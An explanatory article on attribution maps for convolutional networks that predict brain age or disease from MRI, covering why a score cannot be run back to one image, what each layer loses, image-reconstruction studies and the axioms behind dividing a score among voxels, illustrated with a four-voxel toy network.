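# Why a convolutional network's prediction cannot be traced back exactly to voxels, and how attribution methods approximate the answer

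## Voxels, convolutional networks and the question of what drove a prediction

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image by moving small filters across it. In medicine, researchers train such networks to turn a brain scan into a single number, such as an estimate of the person's age or a probability of Alzheimer's disease. Attribution methods relate that number to parts of the scan by producing an attribution map, an image of the same size that gives each point a share in the prediction or a degree of importance for it.

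Brain age is a typical case. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, trained a convolutional network on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 27,538 people with no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. On healthy people whose scans were not used in training, its predictions were off by 2.66 years on average, compared with 2.67 for the best transformer they tested, a newer type of network. Doctors are interested in the difference between predicted and true age because it tends to be larger in people with certain diseases. Weerasekera, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Based Structural Brain Age Estimation in Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia*, used a smaller network and found an average difference of 6.7 years in people with schizophrenia, compared with 0.7 years in healthy controls.

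Suppose such a network predicts an age of 71 for a patient who is 62. The clinician will want to know which parts of the brain led to this prediction. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023) expect patients and clinicians to ask which features the model relies on and whether these resemble the ones a clinician would use.

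*Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* contains attribution maps for two convolutional networks. In multiple cohorts, the highest values fall on the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities deep in the brain, which is plausible because the ventricles grow with age. But attribution results can depend on the method. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, applied several attribution methods to one brain-age model, using scans of 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and of matched healthy people. Some methods gave the regions around the ventricles more weight in the patients than in the controls, and others gave them less. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second model trained from a different random start.

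Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two answers cannot both be true. That follows only if the two methods measure the same quantity, but their formulas differ. Working out what they could be measuring requires knowing what the network computes.

### From voxels to a score

A voxel is one small cube of a three-dimensional scan, stored as an intensity value. Researchers usually align every scan to a standard template so that each grid position matches roughly the same anatomy in every person. A common template, MNI152, has a grid of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels at 1 mm resolution, or about 7.2 million voxels. Many of these lie outside the brain, and networks often use a smaller grid. The brain-age network with the 2.66-year error uses 160 × 192 × 160 voxels, about 4.9 million.

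The network that Weerasekera and colleagues built is small enough to follow from end to end. They first halved the resolution of each scan, from 256 to 128 voxels along each side, so each input voxel blends several voxels of the original. The network also takes the person's sex and scanner type as inputs. The path from image to predicted age consists of five similar blocks and a short final part.

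Each block begins with a convolution. A filter here is a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. At each position the network multiplies the 27 weights by the 27 values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

z(p) = b + Σ w(q) · x(p + q)

Here p is the position in the grid and q runs over the 27 places in the filter. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one part of the brain responds to a similar edge elsewhere. The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. The first block has 16 filters, so it produces 16 grids of values, called channels. In later blocks, each filter spans all the channels of the previous block.

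A normalisation step rescales the output of the convolution. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Next, max pooling divides each channel into cubes of 2 × 2 × 2 values, using a stride of 2, and keeps only the largest value in each cube. This halves the side of the grid and discards seven of every eight values.

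The dimensions of the five blocks follow from this description:

| After block | Grid | Channels | Values in all | Width of the input region behind one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 64 × 64 | 16 | 4,194,304 | 4 voxels |
| 2 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 10 voxels |
| 3 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 64 | 262,144 | 22 voxels |
| 4 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 128 | 65,536 | 46 voxels |
| 5 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 256 | 16,384 | 94 voxels |

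The values in any one row are the network's representation of the image at that layer. By the fifth block, a single value can depend on a cube 94 voxels wide in an image 128 voxels wide, so a large value indicates that some pattern occurred, but only roughly where in the head.

The network ends with a layer of 512 units, again with ReLU, and a linear layer with one output, which multiplies each of the 512 values by a weight, sums the results and adds a bias. Many other networks end with average pooling, which takes the mean of each channel, followed by a linear layer. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, point out that these two steps together amount to a single matrix multiplication. The last stage is therefore easy to break down into contributions from learned features, but not from the voxels the clinician asked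 about.

The score is the number the network outputs, and the decision function f maps the input image to this score. Training sets the network's weights, and f stays fixed afterwards.

For a network that predicts age, the score is the prediction itself, apart from any rescaling into years. A network for diagnosis has one score per class, and a further formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

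P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k))

Here the sum runs over all classes k. With a score of 3 for "disease" and 1 for "healthy", the probability of disease is about 0.88. If the score for "healthy" falls to −1 while the score for "disease" stays at 3, the probability rises to about 0.98. Because a class can become more probable merely when the scores of other classes drop, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with the score rather than the probability in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

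### The linear model as a comparison

A linear model has no hidden layers. It gives each voxel one weight and computes

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

In a linear model, each voxel i contributes its weight times its intensity, and the score is the sum of these terms plus the bias b. If the clinician's 71 had come from such a model, we could list every term, and its sign would show whether that voxel raised or lowered the prediction. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe the signs and sizes of such terms as a standard form of explanation.

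Even here, the terms can be defined in more than one way. The plain sum multiplies each weight by the voxel's value, while Zhuang and colleagues multiply it by the difference between that value and a reference value, which gives different terms. Still, changing a voxel by one unit changes the score by that voxel's weight, whatever the rest of the image contains.

A convolutional network lacks this property. Simonyan and colleagues call its score a highly non-linear function of the image, and they approximate it near a given image with a linear function. The linear function's weights are the gradient, which gives for each voxel the rate at which the score changes when that voxel's intensity changes very slightly and all the others stay the same.

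### A network of four voxels

A very small example contains the same operations. Take an image of four voxels in a row, x1 to x4, and the following network:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

f = 2 · max(h1, h2) − 1

The first two lines are a convolution followed by ReLU. The filter has weights 1 and −1 and a stride of 2, so it covers the first pair of voxels and then the second. It responds when the left voxel of a pair is brighter than the right one. The maximum is the pooling step. The final linear layer has weight 2 and bias −1.

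For the image x = (3, 1, 2, 1), the first pair gives h1 = 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gives h2 = 2 − 1 = 1. Pooling keeps the 2. The score is 2 · 2 − 1 = 3.

The linear model g = x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 also gives 3 for the same image, as the sum of the terms 3, −1, 2 and −1. Raising x3 from 2 to 3 raises g by 1, and raising it from 2 to 5 raises g by 3.

In the four-voxel network, by contrast, the effect of x3 depends on how far it moves and on the values of x1 and x2. When x3 rises from 2 to 3, h2 becomes 2, which only equals h1, so the score stays at 3. When x3 rises to 5, h2 becomes 4, pooling keeps h2 instead, and the score rises to 7. If x1 had been 1 instead of 3, h1 would have been zero, and even the increase in x3 from 2 to 3 would have changed the score.

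Written out, the network consists of three linear formulas and a rule for choosing between them:

- If h1 is positive and larger than h2, then f = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1.
- If h2 is positive and larger than h1, then f = 2·x3 − 2·x4 − 1.
- If both are zero, then f = −1.

(Where h1 and h2 are positive and equal, the first two formulas give the same score.) The image (3, 1, 2, 1) falls under the first formula, so its gradient is (2, −2, 0, 0). The zeros mean that very small changes to x3 or x4 would not change the score. They do not prove that the network ignores the second pair, because x3 and x4 took part in the comparison between h1 and h2 that decided which formula applied. A network with ReLU and max pooling over millions of voxels has the same structure, with an enormous number of linear pieces.

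### Three separate questions

"Which parts of the brain produced this number?" can mean several things, and it helps to ask them one at a time.

- Can someone who has only the score recover the image?
- Can one divide the score among the voxels?
- Do the voxels that the network uses carry information about the target, such as age or disease?

Whether the image can be recovered from its score depends on whether f is injective, meaning that it never gives two different images the same score. Dividing the score among the voxels is a separate problem. In the example, the image and every step of the calculation are known, but it is still unclear how much of the 3 belongs to x3. Answering that requires a rule for dividing the score, and different rules may give different answers.

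Studying f alone cannot answer the question about information, because that question concerns patients and their scans. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that needs only a few regions, perhaps in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance. The regions it leaves out may be just as diseased. A model may also use voxels unrelated to the disease to cancel noise in other voxels. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, warn that overlap between an attribution map and a clinically relevant region does not establish that the model relied on that region.

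A clinician may also want to know which biological change lies behind a prediction. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* points out that attribution methods can identify voxels that matter for a brain-age estimate without showing which feature of the brain those voxels represent. The study therefore compared maps from 1,855 people with separate measurements of their brains. Ventricular volume correlated most strongly with the maps, at 0.69. This correlation is informative about the group, but it does not explain why one patient received an estimate of 71.

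Researchers often describe explaining a finished network from outside as reverse engineering. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, use the term for all methods that produce an explanation after training. Some of these methods require only feeding in images and recording the outputs, while others need the network's weights. Guidotti and colleagues contrast reverse engineering with designing a model that people can understand from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase more narrowly, for identifying the roles of a network's components. Researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does and then check the description.

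The researcher always has the scan and does not need to reconstruct it from the prediction. Guidotti and colleagues define the task of explaining a single outcome so that the inputs include both the model and the record it classified. For the 62-year-old patient, the clinician has all the voxels, the network and the score of 71, and lacks only an account of how the voxels led to the score.

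## Why a prediction cannot be run backwards to one image

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. A function is injective if every preimage contains at most one input, so every output determines its input only if the function is injective.

Like any network that turns a scan into a single number, the network that predicted an age of 71 is not injective, meaning that different images can produce the same score. Infinitely many images produce each score strictly between the lowest and highest that such a network can output. Training cannot change this, because a scan has many dimensions and a score has one.

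### The proof

If we hold all but two voxels fixed, each pair of intensities for those two is a point in a plane, and the network gives every point a score. The score is a continuous function of the two intensities because convolution, ReLU, max pooling and linear layers are all continuous. If this function were also injective, no two points would have the same score.

- The plane is connected, which means that it is all in one piece. A continuous function turns a connected set into a connected set, so the scores fill an interval. The interval contains more than one number, since different points have different scores.
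- Pick a point p whose score lies strictly inside the interval, and remove p from the plane. The rest of the plane is still connected, because a path can go around the hole.
- The scores of the remaining points must therefore fill an interval too. But no other point shares p's score, so these scores are the old interval with an inner number missing, which is two separate pieces.

This is a contradiction, so at least two points have the same score. If intensities have a lower and an upper limit, the same argument works with a rectangle instead of the plane.

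A related argument shows that infinitely many images can have the same score. Suppose that one scan has a score of 60 and another has a score of 80. Changing the first scan gradually into the second also changes the score gradually, so at least one image along the way has a score of 71. There are infinitely many ways to make this change that have no intermediate images in common, and each includes an image with a score of 71.

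The proof depends on continuity, and convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps are all continuous. A discontinuous rule can pack two numbers into one and recover both later. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. This rule is discontinuous because a small change in one number can make the packed number jump. If the second number is 0.5555 and the first rises from 0.1999 to 0.2000, the packed number goes from about 0.16 to about 0.25.

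Computers store numbers with limited precision, so their values are not truly continuous, but counting leads to the same conclusion. A 32-bit score can take at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. Four voxels with 256 grey levels each already allow that many different images, and a fifth voxel multiplies the number by 256, so some images must share a score.

The proof can also be applied to realistic scans, the kind a clinician would care about, even though most of these images look nothing like a brain. Realistic brains also vary continuously in more than one way. If ventricle size and cortical thickness can change independently, they can replace the two voxels in the proof, and different realistic brains will then have the same predicted age.

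### What a preimage looks like

At most images the gradient of the score is not zero, so nearby images with the same score form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of all images. For the brain-age network, whose images have 160 × 192 × 160 voxels, the surface has 4,915,199 dimensions in a space of 4,915,200. Within one linear piece of the network the surface is flat, and a changed image stays on it if the voxel changes, each multiplied by its gradient, add up to zero.

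The four-voxel network is small enough to write out its preimages in full. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4), and its score is 2 · max(h1, h2) − 1. All of these images have a score of 3:

| Image | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (10, 8, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1, 0, 50) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 1, 3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In (10, 8, 2, 1) the first two voxels are each brighter by 7 than in the original image, so their difference is unchanged. In (3, 1, 0, 50) the last voxel is fifty times as bright as in the original. In (2, 1, 3, 1) the second pair of voxels determines the score instead of the first, so someone who knows only that the score is 3 cannot tell which half of the image produced it.

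The whole preimage of 3 consists of two pieces:

- images with x1 − x2 = 2 and x3 − x4 ≤ 2
- images with x3 − x4 = 2 and x1 − x2 ≤ 2

Each piece is three-dimensional, and the pieces meet where both differences equal 2. The preimage of the score −1 is larger, a four-dimensional region that contains every image in which x1 ≤ x2 and x3 ≤ x4. Inside this region the gradient is zero, and a small change to any voxel doesn't affect the score.

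### What each layer loses

The network loses more information about the image as it computes the score. If two images produce the same values at one layer, they also produce the same values at every later layer. But a layer that maps different inputs to the same output doesn't necessarily lose information about the image, because the earlier layers may never produce those inputs.

A continuous function that produces fewer numbers than it takes in cannot be injective, so some different inputs must give the same output. The network of Weerasekera and colleagues has twice as many values as voxels after its first block, half as many values as voxels after its second, and one value for every 128 voxels after its fifth. So from the second block onwards, many images must share representations.

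A convolution is linear, so it loses only the changes to the image that it turns into zero. The filter in the four-voxel network takes differences, so it loses the overall brightness of each pair. A larger stride loses more because the filter stops at fewer positions, but extra channels can compensate. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, saw this in AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier. Its first convolution has a stride of 4 and turns 154,587 input values into 290,400, but the max pooling that follows leaves only 69,984. When they trained a version of the network together with a second network to reconstruct the image, the error was high even from this first stage, but much lower after they removed the stride of 4.

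The normalisation step loses no information. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel, and *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) shows that the common kinds of normalisation do not interfere with injectivity.

ReLU turns both −50 and −1 into zero, but the layer as a whole loses information only if its other outputs don't preserve the difference. Puthawala and colleagues give an exact condition for when a layer is injective, meaning that it loses no information. Call an output active for an image if its value before ReLU is zero or positive. A ReLU layer without biases is injective if and only if, for every possible image, the weights of the active outputs span the whole input space. If they don't span it for some image, that image can be changed in a direction that has no effect on the active outputs. If the change is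 small enough, the inactive outputs also stay at zero, so the layer gives the same output for both images.

A ReLU layer therefore needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs for its input to be recoverable. Reversing the sign of every voxel reverses the sign of every output before ReLU, so the outputs that are positive for one image are inactive for its negative. With n input values, each of the two images needs at least n active outputs of its own. Twice as many outputs as inputs is also enough with well-chosen weights. The simplest design outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x. An input of 5 becomes (5, 0), an input of −3 becomes (0, 3), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers the input.

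A layer with random weights needs more outputs to be injective. Puthawala and colleagues showed that, as the number of inputs grows, the probability that a layer with independent Gaussian weights is injective tends to zero if it has at most 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs, and to one if it has at least 10.5 times as many. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that there is a single sharp threshold for this ratio. It lies between 4 and 7, and is near 6.698 according to numerical calculations. The threshold is this high because injectivity has to hold for every image, including the one with the fewest active outputs. For any one image, about half of the outputs are active, so a ratio slightly above 2 would usually be enough.

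The first convolution in the network of Weerasekera and colleagues has 16 outputs per voxel, well above all of these figures. This does not prove that the convolution is injective, because its weights come from training, repeat across the grid and cover only 27 voxels at a time. Biases can also reduce the number of outputs that count towards injectivity. Puthawala and colleagues show that an output with a negative bias does not contribute to injectivity on the full input space, because it is inactive for every image close to zero.

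Some networks use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Such a layer is injective if its weights have full rank, meaning that they span the input space. But inverting it may be unstable. With a slope of 0.01, undoing the layer divides negative outputs by 0.01, which turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 0.1.

These results require a layer to distinguish every conceivable input, including images with enormous or negative intensities. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, ask instead whether a layer is injective on a bounded region that contains the data. For example, a layer that only applies ReLU to each voxel is not injective in general, but it loses nothing if all intensities are positive. In their notation the layer subtracts its bias, so a larger bias sets more outputs to zero. They derive the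 largest bias at which the layer is still injective on a given region, and they provide two numerical methods for estimating it. They also give formulas for the inverse, which can be found by solving a system of linear equations once it is known which outputs are nonzero.

Max pooling discards the smaller values in each cube and the position of the largest. In the four-voxel network, it reduces h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 to a single 2, which is why (2, 1, 3, 1) gives the same score as (3, 1, 2, 1). The image may still be recoverable if enough pools overlap in what they measure. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, studied random Gaussian filters arranged in groups, where each group outputs its largest absolute value. With at least four groups per input value, the outputs determine the input except for its overall sign. The same number is enough if each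 group outputs its average absolute value. Group size affects how stable the inverse is, but not whether it exists.

Their result for random filters does not cover pooling after a ReLU, which is the order in most networks. A typical network also has too few pools for the result to apply. The network built by Weerasekera and colleagues never has more than two pooled values per voxel.

Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it reduces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels to 2,048 numbers. Rearranging a channel's values within the grid does not change their mean, so the averages contain no direct record of where a feature occurred.

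The final linear layer in the network of Weerasekera and colleagues turns 512 values into one. Changes to the 512 values that leave their weighted sum the same don't affect the output, and such changes span 511 dimensions. A diagnostic network loses a little more information in the softmax, because only the difference between its two scores matters. Scores of 13 and 11 give the same probability as scores of 3 and 1.

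### How much of the image survives inside a network

The layers before the score may still retain much of the information in the image. To find out how much, researchers try to reconstruct the image from the representation at one layer. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes this task as finding the set of inputs whose features come closest to a target. The experiments below all used photographs rather than brain scans.

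Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x0)‖² / ‖Φ(x0)‖² + λ · R(x)

Here Φ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, x0 is the original photograph and x is the reconstruction. The first term measures how much the representations of x and x0 differ. The second term, weighted by λ, is an image prior, a penalty on images that do not look natural. It keeps intensities within a normal range and discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels.

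They applied the method to a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs. The table gives the number of values at each layer and the average errors at the lowest weight they tested for the smoothness part of the prior.

| Layer | Values | Error in the representation |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 290,400 | 10.0% |
| First max pooling | 69,984 | 21.9% |
| Fifth convolution | 43,264 | 12.6% |
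| Last max pooling | 9,216 | 16.6% |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 12.4% |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 5.3% |

The errors compare representations, not pictures, so a low error for the class scores does not mean that they preserve the image best. The 1,000 class scores are easier to match than 290,400 numbers because far more images produce any given set of them. The pictures became worse with depth. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained recognisable photographs from the convolutional layers, but these grew fuzzier from layer to layer. The last layers yielded parts of the original objects, sometimes in several copies at different positions and sizes.

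Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error in the picture itself. They trained a second network to predict each photograph from its features, using the squared difference between the pixels as the error. The prediction that minimises this error is the average of all natural images with those features, weighted by how likely each one is:

x̂ = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ(x0)]

They call this average the expected preimage. It is sharp where the images in the preimage agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur shows which details the features don't determine. But the average need not belong to the preimage. Suppose only (10, 8, 2, 1), (3, 1, 0, 50) and (2, 1, 3, 1) could have produced the score of 3, and all three are equally likely. Their average is about (5, 3.3, 1.7, 17.3), and the four-voxel network gives it a score of about 2.3, not 3.

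On AlexNet, the reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but gradually lost fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but colours and the approximate positions of objects could still be recovered from the 1,000 class scores. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a picture of a red apple green and then blue, they could recover the colour from the predicted class probabilities each time.

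Most of this information was in the small probabilities of classes that the network had not predicted. Removing the five largest class scores made little difference to the reconstruction. A brain-age network has only one output, so there are no other class probabilities to use.

A good reconstruction can also contain information that did not come from the features. In the same study, Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale pictures. The inverting network still produced colour images. It often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly because it had learned their usual colours, but it got some other areas wrong. A network trained to reconstruct brain scans could likewise fill in normal anatomy that the features never contained.

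Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a theoretical reason why reconstruction works so well. They analysed a single layer with random filters and assumed that the image is a sum of a few filter patterns, at most one from each pool. The filters must nearly preserve lengths, so that the squared length of any such sum differs from that of its coefficients by at most a fraction δ. Passing the pooled values back through the same filters then gives a reconstruction x̂ with a limited error. If one uses the same δ throughout, which makes the bound slightly looser, it reads

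‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ [5δ / (1 − δ)] · √[(1 + δ) / (1 − δ)] · ‖x‖

For δ = 0.05, the error is at most 28% of the length of the image. The bound passes 100% at about δ = 0.15. A blank image already has an error of 100%, so the bound is informative only for filters that preserve lengths very well.

Gilbert and colleagues also measured errors on VGGNet, another image classifier. They reconstructed the activations after each of the first four pooling layers and used a separately trained network to decode them into pictures. The relative errors in the pictures were 0.42, 0.69, 0.33 and 0.38. But when they gave the decoder random activations instead, the error at the fourth layer was still only 0.44. The decoder also received the positions of the maxima in each pool, which alone were enough to recover rough shapes. Much of the apparent success at that depth therefore came from the decoder and the positions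 rather than the reconstructed activations.

The pooled representation does not include the positions of the maximum values. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) point out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that DeconvNet, a method for tracing activations back to the image, copies these positions from the original calculation instead of inferring them.

### Newer methods generate the missing detail

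Recent methods use generative models, which can produce many realistic images for the same features instead of one blurred average. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained such a model on the last feature map before global averaging in ResNet50 and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. For the newer classifiers, the generated images closely resembled the originals, including their colours and fine details. For ResNet50, they mostly showed the right objects in the right places, but with less accurate colours and textures.

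Neukirch and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the averaged features. For 10,000 photographs they checked how often the classifier gave the generated picture the same class as the original:

| Classifier | From the full feature map | From the averages |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

The classifiers compute the class from the averages, so a picture with exactly the same averages would always receive the same class. The generative model failed to produce such pictures most of the time. The experiment therefore shows how much harder it is to find a matching image once the positions are gone, not that averaging destroyed most of the information about the class.

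In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that exact recovery is usually impossible and that a method has to generate whatever the features do not determine. Their method uses one network to estimate the average of the images that fit the features, and how much and where those images vary. It then draws a random starting point from this distribution, and a second network, which also uses the features, turns it into a detailed picture. Each draw gives a different picture for the same features.

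They tested this on five modern networks, including ConvNeXt and DINOv3, which was trained without labels. CLIP, a separate model that had no access to the features, gave the recovered picture the same class as the original in 79% to 81% of cases. The features of current networks therefore retain much of a photograph's content.

Realistic detail can still be wrong, though. In one test on ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues compared their full method with a version that started from the estimated average alone, without random variation. The simpler version was closer to the original pixel by pixel, but its pictures looked worse and were less useful to other vision models. Adding plausible detail moves a picture away from the original wherever the guess is wrong. This hardly matters for a photograph of a street, but a small lesion in a reconstructed scan might be real or invented. Perera and colleagues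 did not test medical images and leave specialised data to future work.

### Different images with the same representation

Some merging of images is useful. A brain-age network should give the same answer if the noise in a scan changes slightly or the patient's head lies at a different angle. Merging is excessive when the merged images differ in a way that matters for the task.

In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) give an example from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They changed a picture of a 3 into one that looks like a 6 and another that looks like a 4, and the first layer had identical values for all three. Because this layer has only 100 units for 784 pixels, some images had to share a representation, but they did not have to look like different digits. The later layers cannot separate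 the three pictures, however well they are trained.

How much a layer merges also depends on the image. In a second network with 3,500 units in its first layer, Behrmann and colleagues counted the active units for each test picture. With 784 or more active units, they took the preimage to be a single image. With fewer than about 720, the preimage was infinitely large, and in between it could be either finite or infinite. They tried to alter pictures with finite preimages, but the active units fixed the image so closely that any possible change was too small to see.

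Vision scientists use the word metamers for stimuli that differ physically but cause the same response. Networks have near-metamers too. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the weight of the image prior, their method produced pictures that matched the network's representations very accurately but barely resembled natural images. Their other experiments therefore gave recognisable pictures because of the prior, since most of the images that match a representation are unrecognisable.

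The four-voxel network also gives the same score to different images, such as (3, 1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 50). If a value of 50 in the fourth voxel indicated a lesion, this network would miss it.

### Preserving information and using it

A layer can preserve information that later layers ignore. Even if someone could reconstruct a patient's scan almost perfectly from the last layer before the score, this would not show that the network had based its prediction on everything visible in the reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi draw this distinction when they compare their method with DeconvNet. DeconvNet is used to study how a network obtains an output, whereas their method is used to find the information that the output preserves.

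Perera and colleagues heavily compressed ConvNeXt's features and retrained their reconstruction method on the compressed version. The classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point from 86.4%, but the reconstructions became much worse. A standard measure of their visible difference from the original image rose from 0.17 to 0.35. Much of what the uncompressed features preserved about the image was therefore almost irrelevant to classifying it.

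A prediction can sometimes be run backwards to one image if the candidates are limited to a known set of scans. The proof at the start of this section concerns all possible images, but a hospital has a finite number of scans. If it records each predicted age to enough decimal places, every scan in its archive may well have a different predicted age. The network is then injective on that archive, and a look-up table of predicted ages and scans inverts it exactly.

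The table would fail for any scan outside the archive. Even within the archive, it would only identify the scan that produced a prediction, not show how the scan's voxels contributed to it. A patient number would identify the scan just as well, even though it isn't computed from the voxels.

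## What a voxel's contribution to a prediction can mean

A voxel's contribution is the share of the score that a stated rule assigns to it. Finding this share does not require the network to have an inverse. For example, the linear model g = x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 has no inverse, but its score of 3 for the image (3, 1, 2, 1) divides directly into the terms 3, −1, 2 and −1.

These terms compare the image with a reference image, called the baseline, which here is black, with every voxel zero. With a grey baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1), each voxel contributes its weight times its difference from the baseline, which gives 2, 0, 1 and 0. These contributions also add up to 3, because g is zero for both baselines. For a linear model, the baseline is the only thing we have to choose.

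### An invertible network with no unique division

Conversely, a network can be invertible and still leave the division open. Take two voxels and two layers:

a = x1 − x2

b = x2 + ReLU(a)

The first layer replaces x1 with a and keeps x2. The second layer keeps a and replaces x2 with b. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the image, because x2 = b − ReLU(a) and x1 = a + x2.

The output b is the larger of the two voxel values. For the image (3, 2) it is 3, and for a black image it is 0. If we start from the black image and switch on x1 first, b rises from 0 to 3 and x2 adds nothing, so the contributions of x1 and x2 are 3 and 0. If we switch on x2 first, b rises to 2 and x1 adds 1, so the contributions are 1 and 2. Both divisions account for the whole rise, and being able to recover the image does not help us choose between them.

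The difficulty comes from interaction, which means that the effect of one voxel depends on the value of another. Without interaction, the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each voxel:

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

These functions need not be linear. Moving voxel i from its baseline value x′i to its actual value xi changes the score by fi(xi) − fi(x′i), whatever values the other voxels have, so for a given baseline there is only one way to divide the total change in score among the voxels. When voxels interact, part of the change depends on several voxels together, and dividing that part among them requires a rule.

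The choice of baseline also affects how an interaction is divided between voxels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function x1 · x2 and the image (1, 1) as an example. With a baseline of (0, 0), two common methods give each voxel half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit because x1 has the same value in the baseline and the image.

### Four meanings of "contribution"

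A clinician who asks how much a voxel contributed could mean at least four different questions, and their answers differ for the four-voxel network. The network's score is 2 · max(ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x3 − x4)) − 1, which is 3 for the image (3, 1, 2, 1) and −1 for a black image.

The clinician may want the local sensitivity, meaning how much the score changes when each voxel changes slightly. This is the gradient, which is (2, −2, 0, 0) at the image (3, 1, 2, 1). It can miss a voxel that mattered a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole score of 1 comes from x. Munroe and colleagues call this the saturation problem, and add that gradient maps are often noisy because voxels with similar intensities can have very different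 gradients.

A voxel's contribution can also mean its removal effect, which is how far the score falls if we replace that voxel with some other value. Setting each voxel to zero in turn gives falls of 2, −2, 0 and 0. These match the gradient only by coincidence. Removing x1 lowers its value by 3, which would reduce the score by 6 at a constant gradient of 2, but the score switches to depending on the second pair of voxels, which limits the fall to 2. Removal effects also do not add up. Removing x3 alone has no effect and removing x1 alone lowers the score by 2, yet removing both lowers it by 4.

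The clinician may instead want to know each voxel's share of a change in score. The score is 4 higher for the actual image than for the black image, and each voxel should receive part of that difference.

Finally, we may ask how the scan differs from a reference image. Subtracting the grey baseline from our image gives (2, 0, 1, 0). This map shows where the scan is unusual, but it does not depend on the network.

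### Requirements for a fair division

Much of the theory concerns shares of a total. Researchers state some requirements, which they call axioms, and then ask which rules satisfy them all. The most common are:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline.
- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of the scores of two other networks, its contributions are the same weighted sum of their contributions.
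- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in a single voxel and have different scores, that voxel's contribution is not zero. If the score never depends on a voxel, its contribution is zero. (Many authors call this second part the dummy axiom.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give every image the same score also give the same contributions, even if they calculate the score differently.
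- Symmetry: if swapping two voxels never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they contribute equally.

Completeness implies the first part of sensitivity, because when only one voxel changes, that voxel must account for the whole difference in the prediction. The gradient satisfies neither property, as the flat function above shows.

Implementation invariance matters because different networks can often compute the same function. For example, max(h1, h2) equals h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2), so an engineer could build the four-voxel network without a pooling step. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training may arrive at either version by chance, and that the contributions should not depend on which. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain the score as a function of the image, but someone who wants to know how this particular network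 computes its score might well count the difference between the versions as part of the answer.

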